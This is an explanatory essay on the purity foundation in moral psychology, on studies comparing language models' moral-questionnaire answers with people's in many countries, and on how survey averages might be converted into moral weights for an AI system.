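Turiel's reply to Shweder, that the two cultures disagreed about facts, resembles the harm account, which came later. The Brahmins whom Shweder interviewed thought it wrong for a son to eat chicken soon after his father's death. According to Gray and colleagues, they believed that it would stop the father's soul from reaching the afterlife. Most people in Chicago would also think it wrong to keep a father's soul from the afterlife, but they don't believe that eating chicken does this.

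A surgeon in 1800 operated with unwashed hands because he had never heard of germs, not because he cared less about patients than a surgeon today. If purity rules work the same way, a country's high purity score reflects its beliefs about souls, bodies and gods, and its underlying values may be much like anyone else's. Restrepo Ochoa, Rebollar and colleagues apply a similar idea to American politics. They argue that liberals and conservatives share a harm-based morality but make different assumptions about who or what is vulnerable.

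Shweder found that Brahmins regarded their rules as binding everywhere, but a concern about harm could explain that. A person who believes that eating chicken traps his father's soul will expect it to do so in Chicago as well. It is harder for Turiel to explain why the Brahmins also spoke of polluting the soul and defiling the body. Pollution is a harm if the polluted soul suffers. But if pollution is bad whether or not anyone suffers, then the concern is still about purity, even if we call it harm.

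A direct test is to ask whether people would keep their verdict if the facts were different. In the study of the brother and sister, they apparently did. Scott, Inbar and Rozin asked Americans about genetically modified food, and 46% both opposed it and agreed that it should be prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. According to the *Purity Evidence List*, these people were also more easily disgusted than the rest. In the title of a commentary written in reply, Gray and Schein state that harm predicts moral judgment thirty times better than disgust does.

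Neither study is decisive. People may say "whatever the benefits" to show how strongly they feel, and someone who hears that a couple's sex did no damage may not believe it. Still, the results make it likely that some people would keep their verdicts after learning new facts, at least in the short run. A belief held since childhood may go on shaping people's reactions after they have given it up.

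### Self-control and cooperation

Fitouchi and colleagues ask why the same societies so often condemn lust, gluttony, drinking, gambling, idleness and immodest clothes. Disgust is a poor explanation, since the food that tempts people to overeat is delicious. Medieval Christian writers worried about lust because they thought its pleasure was intense enough to overpower reason.

Their explanation is that puritan rules are meant to protect cooperation indirectly, by strengthening the self-control it requires. A husband needs self-control to resist temptation and stay faithful, and a worker needs it to overcome laziness and do a fair share of the work. People believe that drink and other pleasures weaken self-control, while fasting, daily prayer and modest dress strengthen it. They therefore expect a drunkard or a glutton to cheat, hit or abandon somebody sooner or later.

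People do seem to associate bodily indulgence with poor self-control. In experiments with more than 6,000 participants in India, the United States, Australia and England, people who read about someone breaking one puritan norm tended to misremember that person as breaking another. The norms were self-discipline at work and sexual restraint, which have little in common except self-control. Fitouchi and Nettle, in *Harmless bodily pleasures are moralized because they are perceived as reducing self-control*, tested the theory more directly in five experiments with over 3,000 people. Some compared people who had increased their indulgence in bodily pleasures with people who had reduced it. The results supported the idea that indulgence makes people seem less self-controlled and less cooperative. It is harder to show that this perception causes the condemnation, since people may also expect less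 self-control and cooperation from someone they already disapprove of.

Kollareth and Russell (2023) welcomed Fitouchi and colleagues' theory. They argue that neither disgust, a tainted soul, nor a smaller role for intention sets purity violations apart from other wrongs. But the theory covers only part of purity. Fitouchi and colleagues deliberately leave out contamination, such as touching excrement. The theory also doesn't fit well with a Brahmin rule against contact with an "impure" person, because touching such a person is not a pleasure anyone needs to resist. It fits the MFQ-2 better, because that questionnaire's strongest purity items are about chastity and virginity.

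Fitouchi and colleagues take no position on whether puritan rules improve self-control. Their theory requires only that people believe they do. That belief could be false, so facts could also change a verdict on this account, but they would be facts about habits and temptation rather than victims.

### Religion in the purity items

A simpler possibility is that purity questions measure how religious people are. The MFQ-1 asks how relevant it is whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of, and an atheist can hardly give a high rating, even if they care about purity. In *Clarifying Measurement Issues With the Purity Subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, Crone and Laham (2023) compared Christians and non-religious people across four samples totaling 8,005 people. They traced the subscale's measurement problems to a single item that served as a proxy for religious identification,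 almost certainly the one about God.

Gray and colleagues go further than Crone and Laham and claim that all purity items measure religion. They point out that many American religious communities teach chastity, so agreeing that chastity is a virtue may reflect a religious upbringing. They also cite research on why purity scores predict opposition to stem-cell research so well, in which a common religious factor seemed to account for both.

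Atari and colleagues left God out of the MFQ-2, so an atheist can now agree with every purity item. But purity still correlated at 0.72 with religiosity in their mostly American sample, which means the two share 52% of their variance. If about 18% of the variance in purity scores is random error, as the average reliability in the 19 countries suggests, only about 30% is neither error nor shared with religiosity.

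Purity and religiosity could be highly correlated without being the same thing, because religion may teach people to care about purity, or people who already care about it may find religion attractive. The link also varies between countries. In a Turkish survey of 1,099 people, none of the six moral foundations correlated with religiosity above 0.38. Nearly all Turks grow up among Muslim norms about sex and modesty, so less religious Turks may hold those norms too.

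Because of this overlap, an adviser in the United States who gives more weight to purity, as the MFQ-2 measures it, will mostly move closer to what religious people think about sex. This is much less true in Turkey.

### Morality as cooperation

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry has proposed a theory that leaves purity off the list. According to morality as cooperation, moral rules are solutions to problems that arise whenever people live together. The theory uses game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperation:

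- helping one's family
- loyalty to one's group
- returning favours
- bravery
- deference to superiors
- dividing disputed goods fairly
- respecting other people's property

Loyalty and authority have close counterparts in Curry and his colleagues' theory of morality as cooperation. Care is not a separate category, because they think family and group loyalty already cover it. Purity is missing because avoiding infection or keeping one's soul clean is not, on the face of it, a way of cooperating. If Fitouchi and colleagues are right, many purity rules could fit the theory because they support cooperation.

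In 2019, Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse tested the theory on ethnographers' accounts of 60 societies. They found 962 passages that described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad, and all but one described the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could earn admiration as a show of dominance. This is strong evidence that the seven are close to universal, but it can't show that purity is not a moral concern, because the researchers didn't look for purity.

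The Turkish survey compared the two theories' questionnaires and included two games about money. In the public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put in a common pool, which the researchers double and share equally among everyone. In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The games were hypothetical for most participants, but a lottery picked two participants to play for real with 100 lira each.

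Curry's questionnaire predicted behavior better in both games. Its total score correlated at 0.22 with contributions to the pool and at 0.15 with giving, while the MFQ-2 total correlated at 0.06 with contributions and had no clear relationship with giving. Of the separate MFQ-2 foundations, purity had no statistically significant correlation with contributions or giving. Care, proportionality and loyalty had small but significant correlations with contributions, and only care had one with giving.

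These results deserve limited weight. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for less than 5% of the variation in what people contributed. The games were also about cooperation, which Curry's questionnaire measures, and none tested whether people who say they should fast or avoid casual sex actually do so. Across eight outcomes, including religiosity, political views and the games themselves, the MFQ-2 explained 12% of the variance on average and Curry's questionnaire 5%. The MFQ-2 therefore better predicts what else people believe, but neither questionnaire predicts well how they will treat a stranger.

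### What each account implies for advice

Suppose a Brahmin man falls ill six days after his father's death, and his doctor recommends chicken soup. He asks whether eating it would be wrong.

If purity is perceived harm, he is asking what the soup will do to his father. If a priest he trusts told him that the rule has an exception for the sick and that his father's soul is safe, his objection would disappear, because nothing else supported it. If purity is a separate concern, the man could accept that his father is safe and still feel that he would defile himself by eating meat during mourning, just as someone may think it wrong to break a promise to the dead although the dead will never know.

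On the self-control account, the reason for eating matters most. A sick man who takes soup on a doctor's orders is not giving in to appetite, so the rule serves little purpose in his case. If the rule's force is mainly religious, an adviser needs to know what the man's tradition permits. Morality as cooperation would focus on what his living relatives expect of him.

Which account is right affects how an AI system should use a purity weight. If the harm account is right, the system could do without one, provided that it applied its care weight to harm as the man sees it. If it relied on its own beliefs instead and doubted that souls exist, it would find no victim and wrongly tell him that eating the soup was fine. If purity is separate, even a perfect understanding of his beliefs about harm would not fully explain his objection. In a single conversation, the system can ask him whether he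 would still object if he were sure that his father's soul was safe.

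## How current AI systems handle the foundations

One of the MFQ-2's purity items is "I believe chastity is an important virtue." A researcher can ask a language model how well this describes the model itself, or how the average Egyptian would answer. A user might instead ask for advice about moving in with a partner before marriage. The model's answers about itself, its predictions about other people and its advice may differ. A historian can describe a medieval monk's view of lust accurately without sharing it, and some people praise chastity but give their friends different advice.

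Most studies test models' own answers or their predictions of people's answers, although users mainly get advice. The predictions are worst for countries outside the West, and the models' own priorities are closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's. It is less clear whether recent models still give purity less weight than people do.

### Predictions about people in 48 countries

*Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, reports the largest test of models' predictions. It compares their estimates with the MFQ-2 answers of 90,802 people in 48 countries. According to *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026), the researchers first adjusted the human answers to match each country's population in age and sex. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4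 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer each of the 36 items, and repeated every question ten times. That makes 17,280 answers per model, so the total of 103,680 implies six models or settings. They ran similar tests on Meta's LLaMA models and Google's Gemini Pro.

To measure how wrong a model was about a country, they calculated the Euclidean distance between its six predicted scores and the six real ones:

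distance = √(sum of the six squared errors)

A model that is off by half a point on each of the six foundations has a distance of √(6 × 0.25) = 1.22, the same as a model that is off by 1.22 points on purity and exactly right on the rest. The distance therefore shows the size of the overall error, but not its direction or which foundations it comes from.

The distances were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated people's moral concerns in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated them in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to rate care and authority too high in Western countries, and they rated equality and purity too low in most countries, especially the less Western ones.

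Zewail concludes, in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, that the models portray less WEIRD nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are". This goes slightly beyond the evidence, because a model whose predictions for Egypt are too low may have missed a response style, the habit of giving high answers, rather than a moral conviction. The error on purity is harder to explain this way, because missing such a habit would push all the errors for a country in the same direction, but across the 48 countries the models tended to overestimate care and underestimate purity.

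The researchers also checked whether language was the problem. They surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and asked the models the same questions in those languages. The models still underestimated people outside the West. The pattern isn't limited to the MFQ-2, since it also appeared with a questionnaire based on the theory of morality as cooperation, answered in 63 countries and 29 languages.

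The main survey took place online, so its participants were probably more educated and more internationally connected than most people in their countries. If they were also less traditional, the models' purity estimates would look even less accurate against a representative sample.

The models are now old. GPT-4o, the newest OpenAI model that Dolan names, came out in May 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the 48-country comparison with models released in 2026.

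### Answering as a person from a given country

Instead of asking for a prediction, a researcher can tell the model that it is a person from Egypt and then give it the questionnaire. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered the MFQ-2 50 times for each of the 19 countries that Atari and colleagues had surveyed. These are the distances between human and model answers for four of the models, next to the average human score across all six foundations:

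| Country | Human average | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral 123B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.18 | 1.26 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 4.79 |
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 3.74 |
| Ireland | 3.33 | 2.53 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 3.32 |
| New Zealand | 3.22 | 2.49 | 1.35 | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Japan | 2.73 | 4.34 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.71 |

Münker calls these figures mean absolute differences, but some are too large for that. Even a model that answered 1 to every item would differ from the Egyptian averages by a mean of only 3.18 points, but the table has 4.79. The figures would make sense as Euclidean distances. They can still show which countries a model did better or worse on.

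In the table, the three larger models came much closer to Egyptians and Nigerians than to the Irish or New Zealanders, and all three were furthest from the Japanese. This doesn't support Münker's conclusion that the models represent Western countries better than others. The simplest explanation is that the larger models gave fairly high answers whatever the country, which put them close to Egyptians, while the small Mistral model gave low ones. If so, the distances mainly reflect how high people in each country answer.

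The country prompts did change the models' answers, however. For each of the 36 items, Münker tested whether a model's answers differed between countries by more than chance. They did for 34 items in Qwen 2.5 7B, 33 in Qwen 2.5 72B and 32 in Mistral 123B, but only two in Mistral 7B. Llama 3.3 70B varied its answers on all six authority items. Its answers on the care items varied too little to test, so it apparently gave nearly the same ones for every country. The test doesn't show whether the answers changed in the right direction.

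### What models answer for themselves

*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models from Chinese companies answer more like Chinese people than models from American companies do. It gave the MFQ-2 to ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, and ten American ones, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered the questionnaire 20 times in each condition, and the study compared the answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants.

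They first adjusted each person's and each model's answers to average zero. Like a relative score, this removes the effect of answering high or low on everything. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each model and each person, which is 1 if their patterns of priorities are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

All 20 models were more similar to the Americans. The average difference was 0.175, which is large given that the average similarity between a model and a person was only about 0.2. Without a persona, the Chinese models were no more similar to Chinese people than the American models were. Asking in a country's language raised the similarity to its people by 0.017, and telling the model it came from that country raised it by 0.014.

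Care contributed most to the models' greater similarity to the American participants than to the Chinese participants. The Americans and the models rated the care items highest, whereas the Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. Leaving out care reduced the gap in similarity by 0.056, or about a third. Leaving out purity did not reduce it, so low purity scores don't explain the gap. Leaving out loyalty or authority made the models more similar to people in general, so the models' priorities on these two foundations differ from those of both populations.

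The Chinese sample's average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese participants, which makes the sample an awkward benchmark. Even so, every model's answers leaned more strongly toward the Americans than the Chinese average did.

Haslett and colleagues also used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts are justifiable. The models again resembled Americans more than Chinese people. The models and Americans both rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese people did. The MFQ-2's strongest purity items are also about sexual conduct, so on specific acts the models seem less strict about purity than people in China.

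Models could lean toward American views and still differ from the average American. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, used 116 one-sentence stories from an earlier survey of American adults. In one loyalty story, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In a purity story, similar to one from the 1993 interviews, a man has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, to rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4.

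The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated breaches of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong than the Americans did, and breaches of care and fairness as more wrong. The gap was widest for loyalty. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models' ratings were further from the human ratings.

Kirgis suggests that many loyalty stories set loyalty against honesty, which AI companies train for directly. If that is right, the low loyalty ratings partly reflect a preference for honesty. The human ratings come from a single survey published in 2015.

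### The same questions in other languages

The evidence mostly suggests that writing to an AI system in Arabic, as a Muslim in Cairo often will, does not make its answers reflect Egyptian values. Haslett and colleagues discuss a study by Meltem Aksoy (2025), which gave the MFQ-2 to models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral in several languages. The models rated care, loyalty and purity higher in Western languages, such as English and French, than in Chinese or Japanese. The lower ratings for care and loyalty in Japanese arguably fit the culture, since Japan had the lowest score of the 19 countries on both. But Haslett and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that models reason less well in languages for which they have less training text.

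*Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on survey questions about acts such as divorce, bribery and the death penalty, asked in the languages of the original surveys. The model's answers varied by language, but they matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers in all languages clustered around typical Western values.

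The paper is less reliable on the direction of the errors. Vicario and colleagues take a negative deviation to mean that the model is stricter than the local population on sexual and medical questions, but more permissive on the death penalty, suicide and prostitution. At least one of these readings is probably a slip.

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses dilemmas for which people in six language communities had given both a decision and their MFQ-2 scores. The current version of the study tests 13 open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, which came out in 2026. Agreement with the local majority, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Weaker language skills, rather than different values, may explain part of the gap between languages.

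The researchers then checked whether the models' decisions followed the moral scores of the people who had judged each dilemma. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, no foundation had a statistically significant relationship with the decisions. In Russian, purity had a positive relationship and authority a negative one. Care had no significant relationship with the decisions in any language. So changing the language changed the models' decisions but didn't reliably bring them closer to local values.

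### Do these questionnaires measure anything in a model?

A person who calls chastity an important virtue will usually say the same the next day and will probably act a little differently from someone who disagrees, but a language model may not do either. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change which option a model chose. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld".

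*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on the MFQ-1 and two other questionnaires, on sexism and racism. The models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and versions of Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. When the researchers reworded the items without changing their meaning, most models were about as consistent as people. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least three-quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. But listing the answer options in reverse order, which should make no difference, changed many answers.

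The more important test was whether the scores predict the advice models give. Jung and colleagues presented the models with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor performance to a manager. The purity and authority dilemmas came from advice forums on Reddit. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each piece of advice supported the foundation in question. The correlations between questionnaire scores and behavior were weak or negative, for the moral foundations as well as for sexism and racism. If the MFQ-1 worked for models, those with the highest purity scores would also have given the advice most favorable to purity.

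This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the MFQ-1 to choose between two models, but it doesn't rule out much else. The comparison of scores with advice covered only 16 models, so a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. It also compared the models only with one another. If all 16 gave purity much less weight than people do, both on the questionnaire and in their advice, the small differences between them could be random. The correlation would then be zero even though the questionnaire had correctly shown the low weight they all give purity.

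Some of the expected relationships held, so the models' answers are not just noise. As in people, higher authority scores in the models correlated (0.43) with higher scores on "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection.

The objection also does little to weaken the findings about predictions. The researchers can check a model's predictions of how Moroccans answer a survey against what Moroccans said, whether or not the model has values of its own. Unstable answers are still a nuisance, but Zewail and colleagues asked every question ten times and found the same pattern with a second questionnaire.

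*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models as they processed text about each foundation. Care and purity were clearly distinct from the other foundations in nearly all of them, while loyalty and authority almost coincided. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 of the 14. A model that rates purity low can therefore probably still tell it from other concerns. But the distinction could come simply from the different words people use for each subject, and it doesn't show how much weight a model gives purity in a decision.

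The evidence that AI systems make errors when predicting other populations' moral views holds up best, followed by the evidence of a broad lean toward Western priorities, which appears across several methods. Differences between individual models on a single foundation deserve little trust.

### Models released in 2026

The most direct recent evidence on purity comes from Norway, and it is mixed. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compared models with 1,282 Norwegians on the 30-item MFQ-1. Three models passed its attention check: Gemma 4 E4B, from 2026, and two Qwen3 models from 2025. Even these had to be given the items one at a time, because their answers to batches of items weren't good enough to analyze.

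The Norwegians averaged 26.7 for care, 27.0 for fairness, 21.6 for loyalty, 22.0 for authority and 20.0 for purity. (Gemma scored 33.0 for care, so the totals here must run from 6 to 36 rather than from 0 to 30.) Gemma was about six points above the Norwegians on care and fairness, and close to them on the other three. Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 for purity, 6.7 points above the Norwegian average, and the smaller Qwen3-8B was above it by a similar amount.

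The Qwen3 results clearly contradict the idea that language models always score low on purity. Whether Gemma underweights purity depends on what underweighting means. Its raw purity score was normal for Norway, but its care score was so high that it gave purity less priority relative to care than Norwegians do. Norway is also secular, so a model that matches Norwegians on purity would probably still score well below Egyptians or Nigerians.

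*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) covers larger models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Ten models each made about 1,700 choices between pairs of acts, from which the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Acts related to purity had the lowest average rating in all ten models. Their average across models was 972, compared with 1,019 for acts related to authority, which had the highest. Under the Elo formula, an act rated 1,019 beats one rated 972 about 57% of the time, so the difference is small. The ratings are also hard to turn into weights, because a low rating means mild disapproval if the models were picking the worse act of each pair, but strong disapproval if they were picking the better one.

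There is good evidence that models up to GPT-4o underestimate other people's purity scores, but later models haven't been tested for this. When models answer for themselves, some score low on purity and others score high, while very high care scores are more consistent across models. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that newer models have stopped underweighting purity, or that they all still do.

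### Possible causes of the Western lean

The usual explanation is that the training text is mostly Western. Haslett and colleagues cite an estimate that about half the text on the web is in English. If a model's training text includes little by or about Moroccans, the model may rely on patterns from the people that text covers most. Atari, one of Zewail's co-authors, told Dolan that models may predict moral values more accurately in countries with more press freedom, such as Sweden and the Netherlands. A freer press could provide more honest text for training, but such countries also tend to be rich and Western, so the correlation is weak evidence that press freedom is the cause.

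Farid and colleagues could examine training text more directly because the developers of the model OLMo 2 have published the text they used. They searched it for phrases that also appeared in the model's answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were copied, so the model wasn't simply repeating moral opinions from its training text. About 89% of the web pages matched to Chinese answers were in Chinese, and the sources for Chinese, Hindi and Russian answers came mostly from the matching cultural region. The problem is therefore not just a lack of any local text. But a shared phrase doesn't prove that a page influenced the model's moral judgment.

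Older models give a reason to suspect that the later stages of training cause low scores on these foundations. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert and colleagues, 2024) gave the MFQ-1 to language models such as BERT, which had learned from text but had not been tuned into chatbots. They put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. If ordinary text were enough to produce low scores, these models should have had them too. The comparison is only suggestive, because they were much smaller than today's models and answered questions in a different way.

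After a chatbot has learned from text, people usually rate its answers, and the company trains it to produce more of what they prefer. Dolan notes that these raters are often Western. Companies also aim for models that are "helpful, honest, and harmless", and harmlessness is close to what the MFQ-2 calls care. Haslett and colleagues argue that this could explain why models, including those made in China, rate care so highly. It explains less about the models' tolerant views on homosexuality and casual sex, unless the training also builds in a Western idea of what counts as harm.

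Chinese companies may also have trained their models partly on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged DeepSeek did. That would explain why Chinese and American models are so alike, but not why the American models lean the way they do.

Kirgis found that models from the same company tend to have similar moral profiles. The company's tuning could explain this, but so could training text, which its models often share. Asking one model the same questions before and after tuning would be a better test, but Kirgis and Haslett's team tested only finished chatbots. If purity fell and care rose during tuning, developers could change the balance by choosing different raters or giving them different instructions, without collecting new text from Morocco or Indonesia.

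## From survey averages to an AI's weights

A developer who wants a model to weigh the moral foundations as most of the world does can start from survey scores. Getting from a table of national averages to a model's answers takes five more steps, and the data don't determine how to do any of them.

| Step | The choice | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference population | Everyone in the world, or people in the user's own country | The developer |
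| Country weights | By population, or each country equally | The developer, limited by which countries researchers surveyed |
| Kind of score | Raw or relative | The developer, using items that psychologists wrote |
| Conversion into weights | Where zero lies, and how widely the weights spread | The developer |
| Description of the case | Which foundations each option honours or violates | A human rater or a model, case by case |

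The people in the reference population answer the questionnaire, but they have no say in what happens to their answers.

### Averaging 19 countries

To weight countries by population, the developer multiplies each country's score by its population, adds up the results and divides by the total population. For purity, Nigeria contributes 3.80 × 227.9 million, Egypt 4.19 × 114.5 million, and so on. The 19 products add up to 3,959 million. Dividing by 1,190 million people gives 3.33. These are the results for all six foundations, using the national averages from Atari and colleagues and United Nations population figures for 2023:

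| Foundation | Weighted by population | Each country equal | Relative score (by population) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.97 | 3.96 | +0.33 |
| Equality | 2.98 | 3.00 | −0.67 |
| Proportionality | 3.96 | 3.90 | +0.31 |
| Loyalty | 3.81 | 3.74 | +0.17 |
| Authority | 3.83 | 3.78 | +0.18 |
| Purity | 3.33 | 3.19 | −0.32 |

The two methods nearly agree. Purity changes most, by 0.14 points, because Nigeria and Egypt have high purity scores and 29% of the people.

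The methods differ much more in whose answers count. If every country counts equally, one New Zealander has as much influence as 44 Nigerians. If countries are weighted by population, each of the 205 Nigerians in the survey represents 1.1 million people, and each of the 205 New Zealanders represents 25,000. A bias in the Nigerian sample, which included too few Muslims, then matters more than a bias in any other. Even so, if Nigeria's true purity score were 0.2 points higher, the overall average would rise by only 0.04.

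### The missing countries

The 19 countries have 14.7% of the world's people. India, China, the United States and Indonesia, none of which is among them, have 43%.

The largest gap in coverage is Asia, which has 4.86 billion of the world's 8.30 billion people, or 59%, according to *All countries*, a table from INED, the French institute for population studies. The only Asian countries among the 19 are Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have 14% of the group's population. African countries have 42% of the group's population, although Africa has only 19% of the world's people.

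Giving each region its true share, as pollsters often do to correct such an imbalance, would not work here. Three-quarters of the people in the three Asian countries are Japanese, so Japan alone would determine about 44% of the world average.

A better way to see the uncertainty is to guess the missing scores. Suppose that Americans answer like New Zealanders and Indonesians like Egyptians. The averages for all 23 countries then depend on India and China:

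| Guess | Care | Purity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India like Egypt, China like Japan | 3.83 | 3.38 | 0.45 |
| India and China both like Japan | 3.41 | 2.90 | 0.51 |
| India and China both like Egypt | 4.24 | 3.85 | 0.39 |

The first guess fits the limited evidence on India best, and it gives almost the same purity score as the 19 countries, but only by coincidence, because a high guess for India and a low one for China cancel out. The purity score varies by almost a point across the three guesses. The gap between care and purity varies much less, partly because it is small in both Egypt and Japan. So 3.33 is the purity score of the 19 countries and should not be presented as the world's.

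The 48-country survey by Zewail and colleagues would be a much better basis because it is far larger and includes the United States and Indonesia. However, Dolan's account of it reports how wrong the models were but not the national averages this calculation needs.

An average also doesn't show what a majority thinks. Suppose two people give care half a point more weight than purity, and a third person gives purity two points more than care. On average the three favour purity by a third of a point, although two of them favour care. A developer who wants to follow the majority needs the individual answers to work out what each person would choose and then count the choices.

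### Turning scores into weights

The foundation weights are numbers for how much each foundation counts when the AI judges a case. To get them from the survey scores, it makes sense to subtract 1 from each score first, because the questionnaire's scale starts at 1 and a person who answers 1 to every purity item presumably gives purity no weight. Purity then has 78% of the weight of care (2.33 ÷ 2.97). Using the raw scores would give it 84% (3.33 ÷ 3.97).

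Relative scores remove the habit of answering high or low on everything, but they can't serve as weights directly. Purity's is −0.32, and a negative weight would count in favour of an option that violates purity. Adding 1 to every relative score solves this, although another constant would do so too and would give different weights. These are purity's weights as a percentage of care's under each method:

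| Method | 19 countries | Ireland | Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 84% | 63% | 96% |
| Raw score minus 1 | 78% | 50% | 94% |
| Relative score plus 1 | 51% | 11% | 84% |

The method matters far more than the country weights. Counting countries equally would lower the 84% only to 81%, while using relative scores lowers it to 51%. Two developers with the same data and the same reference population could therefore build quite different models.

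A deeper problem with all three methods is that the questionnaire measures how well a statement describes a person, not how much harm that person would accept to avoid something impure. Choices between conflicting concerns would be better evidence. The Moral Machine experiment collected such choices for traffic accidents in which a self-driving car must spare one group or another. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experiment gathered 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Researchers can use these decisions to estimate how strongly people in each country prefer to save the young over the old, or more lives over fewer. A similar experiment on loyalty, authority and purity would give a developer weights without a conversion step.

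### A simple scoring rule

Once the weights exist, the model needs a way to apply them. A simple rule is to score each option:

score = sum over the six foundations of (weight × effect)

The effect runs from −2, if the option seriously violates a foundation, to +2, if the option clearly honours it. The model recommends the option with the highest score.

For example, a woman learns that her uncle, who owns the family shop, pays a young cashier less than the legal wage. She can report him to the labour inspector or say nothing. Saying nothing scores zero. Reporting him helps the cashier (care +1), secures the pay the cashier has earned (proportionality +1) and betrays a relative (loyalty −2). Equality and purity are not involved.

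The effect on authority depends on who the authority is. If it is the uncle, as an elder of the family, reporting him is an act of disrespect (−1). If it is the state, reporting him upholds the law (+1). With the raw, population-weighted scores of the 19 countries, reporting scores 3.97 + 3.96 − 2 × 3.81 − 3.83 = −3.52 in the first case and +4.14 in the second. Irish and Egyptian weights lead to the same verdicts:

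| Weights | If the uncle is the authority | If the state is the authority |
|---|---|---|
| 19 countries | −3.52 | +4.14 |
| Ireland | −2.33 | +4.65 |
| Egypt | −4.27 | +4.09 |

Changing who counts as the authority moves the score by 7 to 8 points and reverses the advice, while replacing Irish weights with Egyptian ones moves it by less than 2 points and does not change the advice. The questionnaire's authority items cover parents, elders, traditions and strong leaders, but not what to do when an elder breaks the law.

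Weights can still decide a close case. If the weights are relative scores plus 1 and the uncle is the authority, Irish weights produce a tie, while Egyptian weights still favour silence (−1.09). Using raw scores also lets response style affect the verdict. When the uncle is the authority, the four effects add up to −1, so if people habitually answer half a point higher, the score for reporting him falls by half a point, even if their priorities match everyone else's.

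Purity has the same difficulty as authority, because its weight doesn't determine whether beef, pork, alcohol or sex before marriage is impure, and people who give purity the same weight disagree about all four. The strongest purity items are about sexual conduct, so applying the weight to food is an extrapolation. The rule also lets every concern be traded off against others. A Muslim who regards pork as forbidden doesn't weigh the prohibition against a host's feelings, but under this rule a large enough benefit elsewhere would always outweigh the prohibition.

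Whoever describes the cases therefore has more influence than whoever sets the weights. If a developer leaves the descriptions to a language model, that model's assumptions influence the answer again at the last step. If it describes a case as involving no impurity, the resulting score of zero cancels the purity weight, however carefully the developer calculated it.

### Is the world majority the right reference?

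The main argument for a world reference is that it counts each person equally. People all over the world use the same few models, and a developer who doesn't choose a reference population still ends up with one. Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that a model deployed in a hundred countries brings one population's moral defaults to all of them. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, yet models' answers resemble Americans' more than most other populations'. An Egyptian and an Irish user could both accept counting everyone's opinion equally, although each would dislike some of the results.

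One objection to using the population-weighted average is that it can misrepresent individual countries. South Africa's scores are within 0.24 points of it on every foundation, but Nigeria, Mexico, Japan and Egypt, which have half the people in the 19 countries, are about half a point or more away from it on purity. A model that gave purity the average weight would take it too lightly for most Egyptians and too seriously for most Japanese people.

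How much this matters depends on the task. Dao-Sy and colleagues mention a content moderator who asks a model whether a post mocking a religion should stay online. People in many countries will see the same post, so some compromise between their values is unavoidable. But a woman deciding whether to move in with her partner doesn't need an answer that also suits people in other countries.

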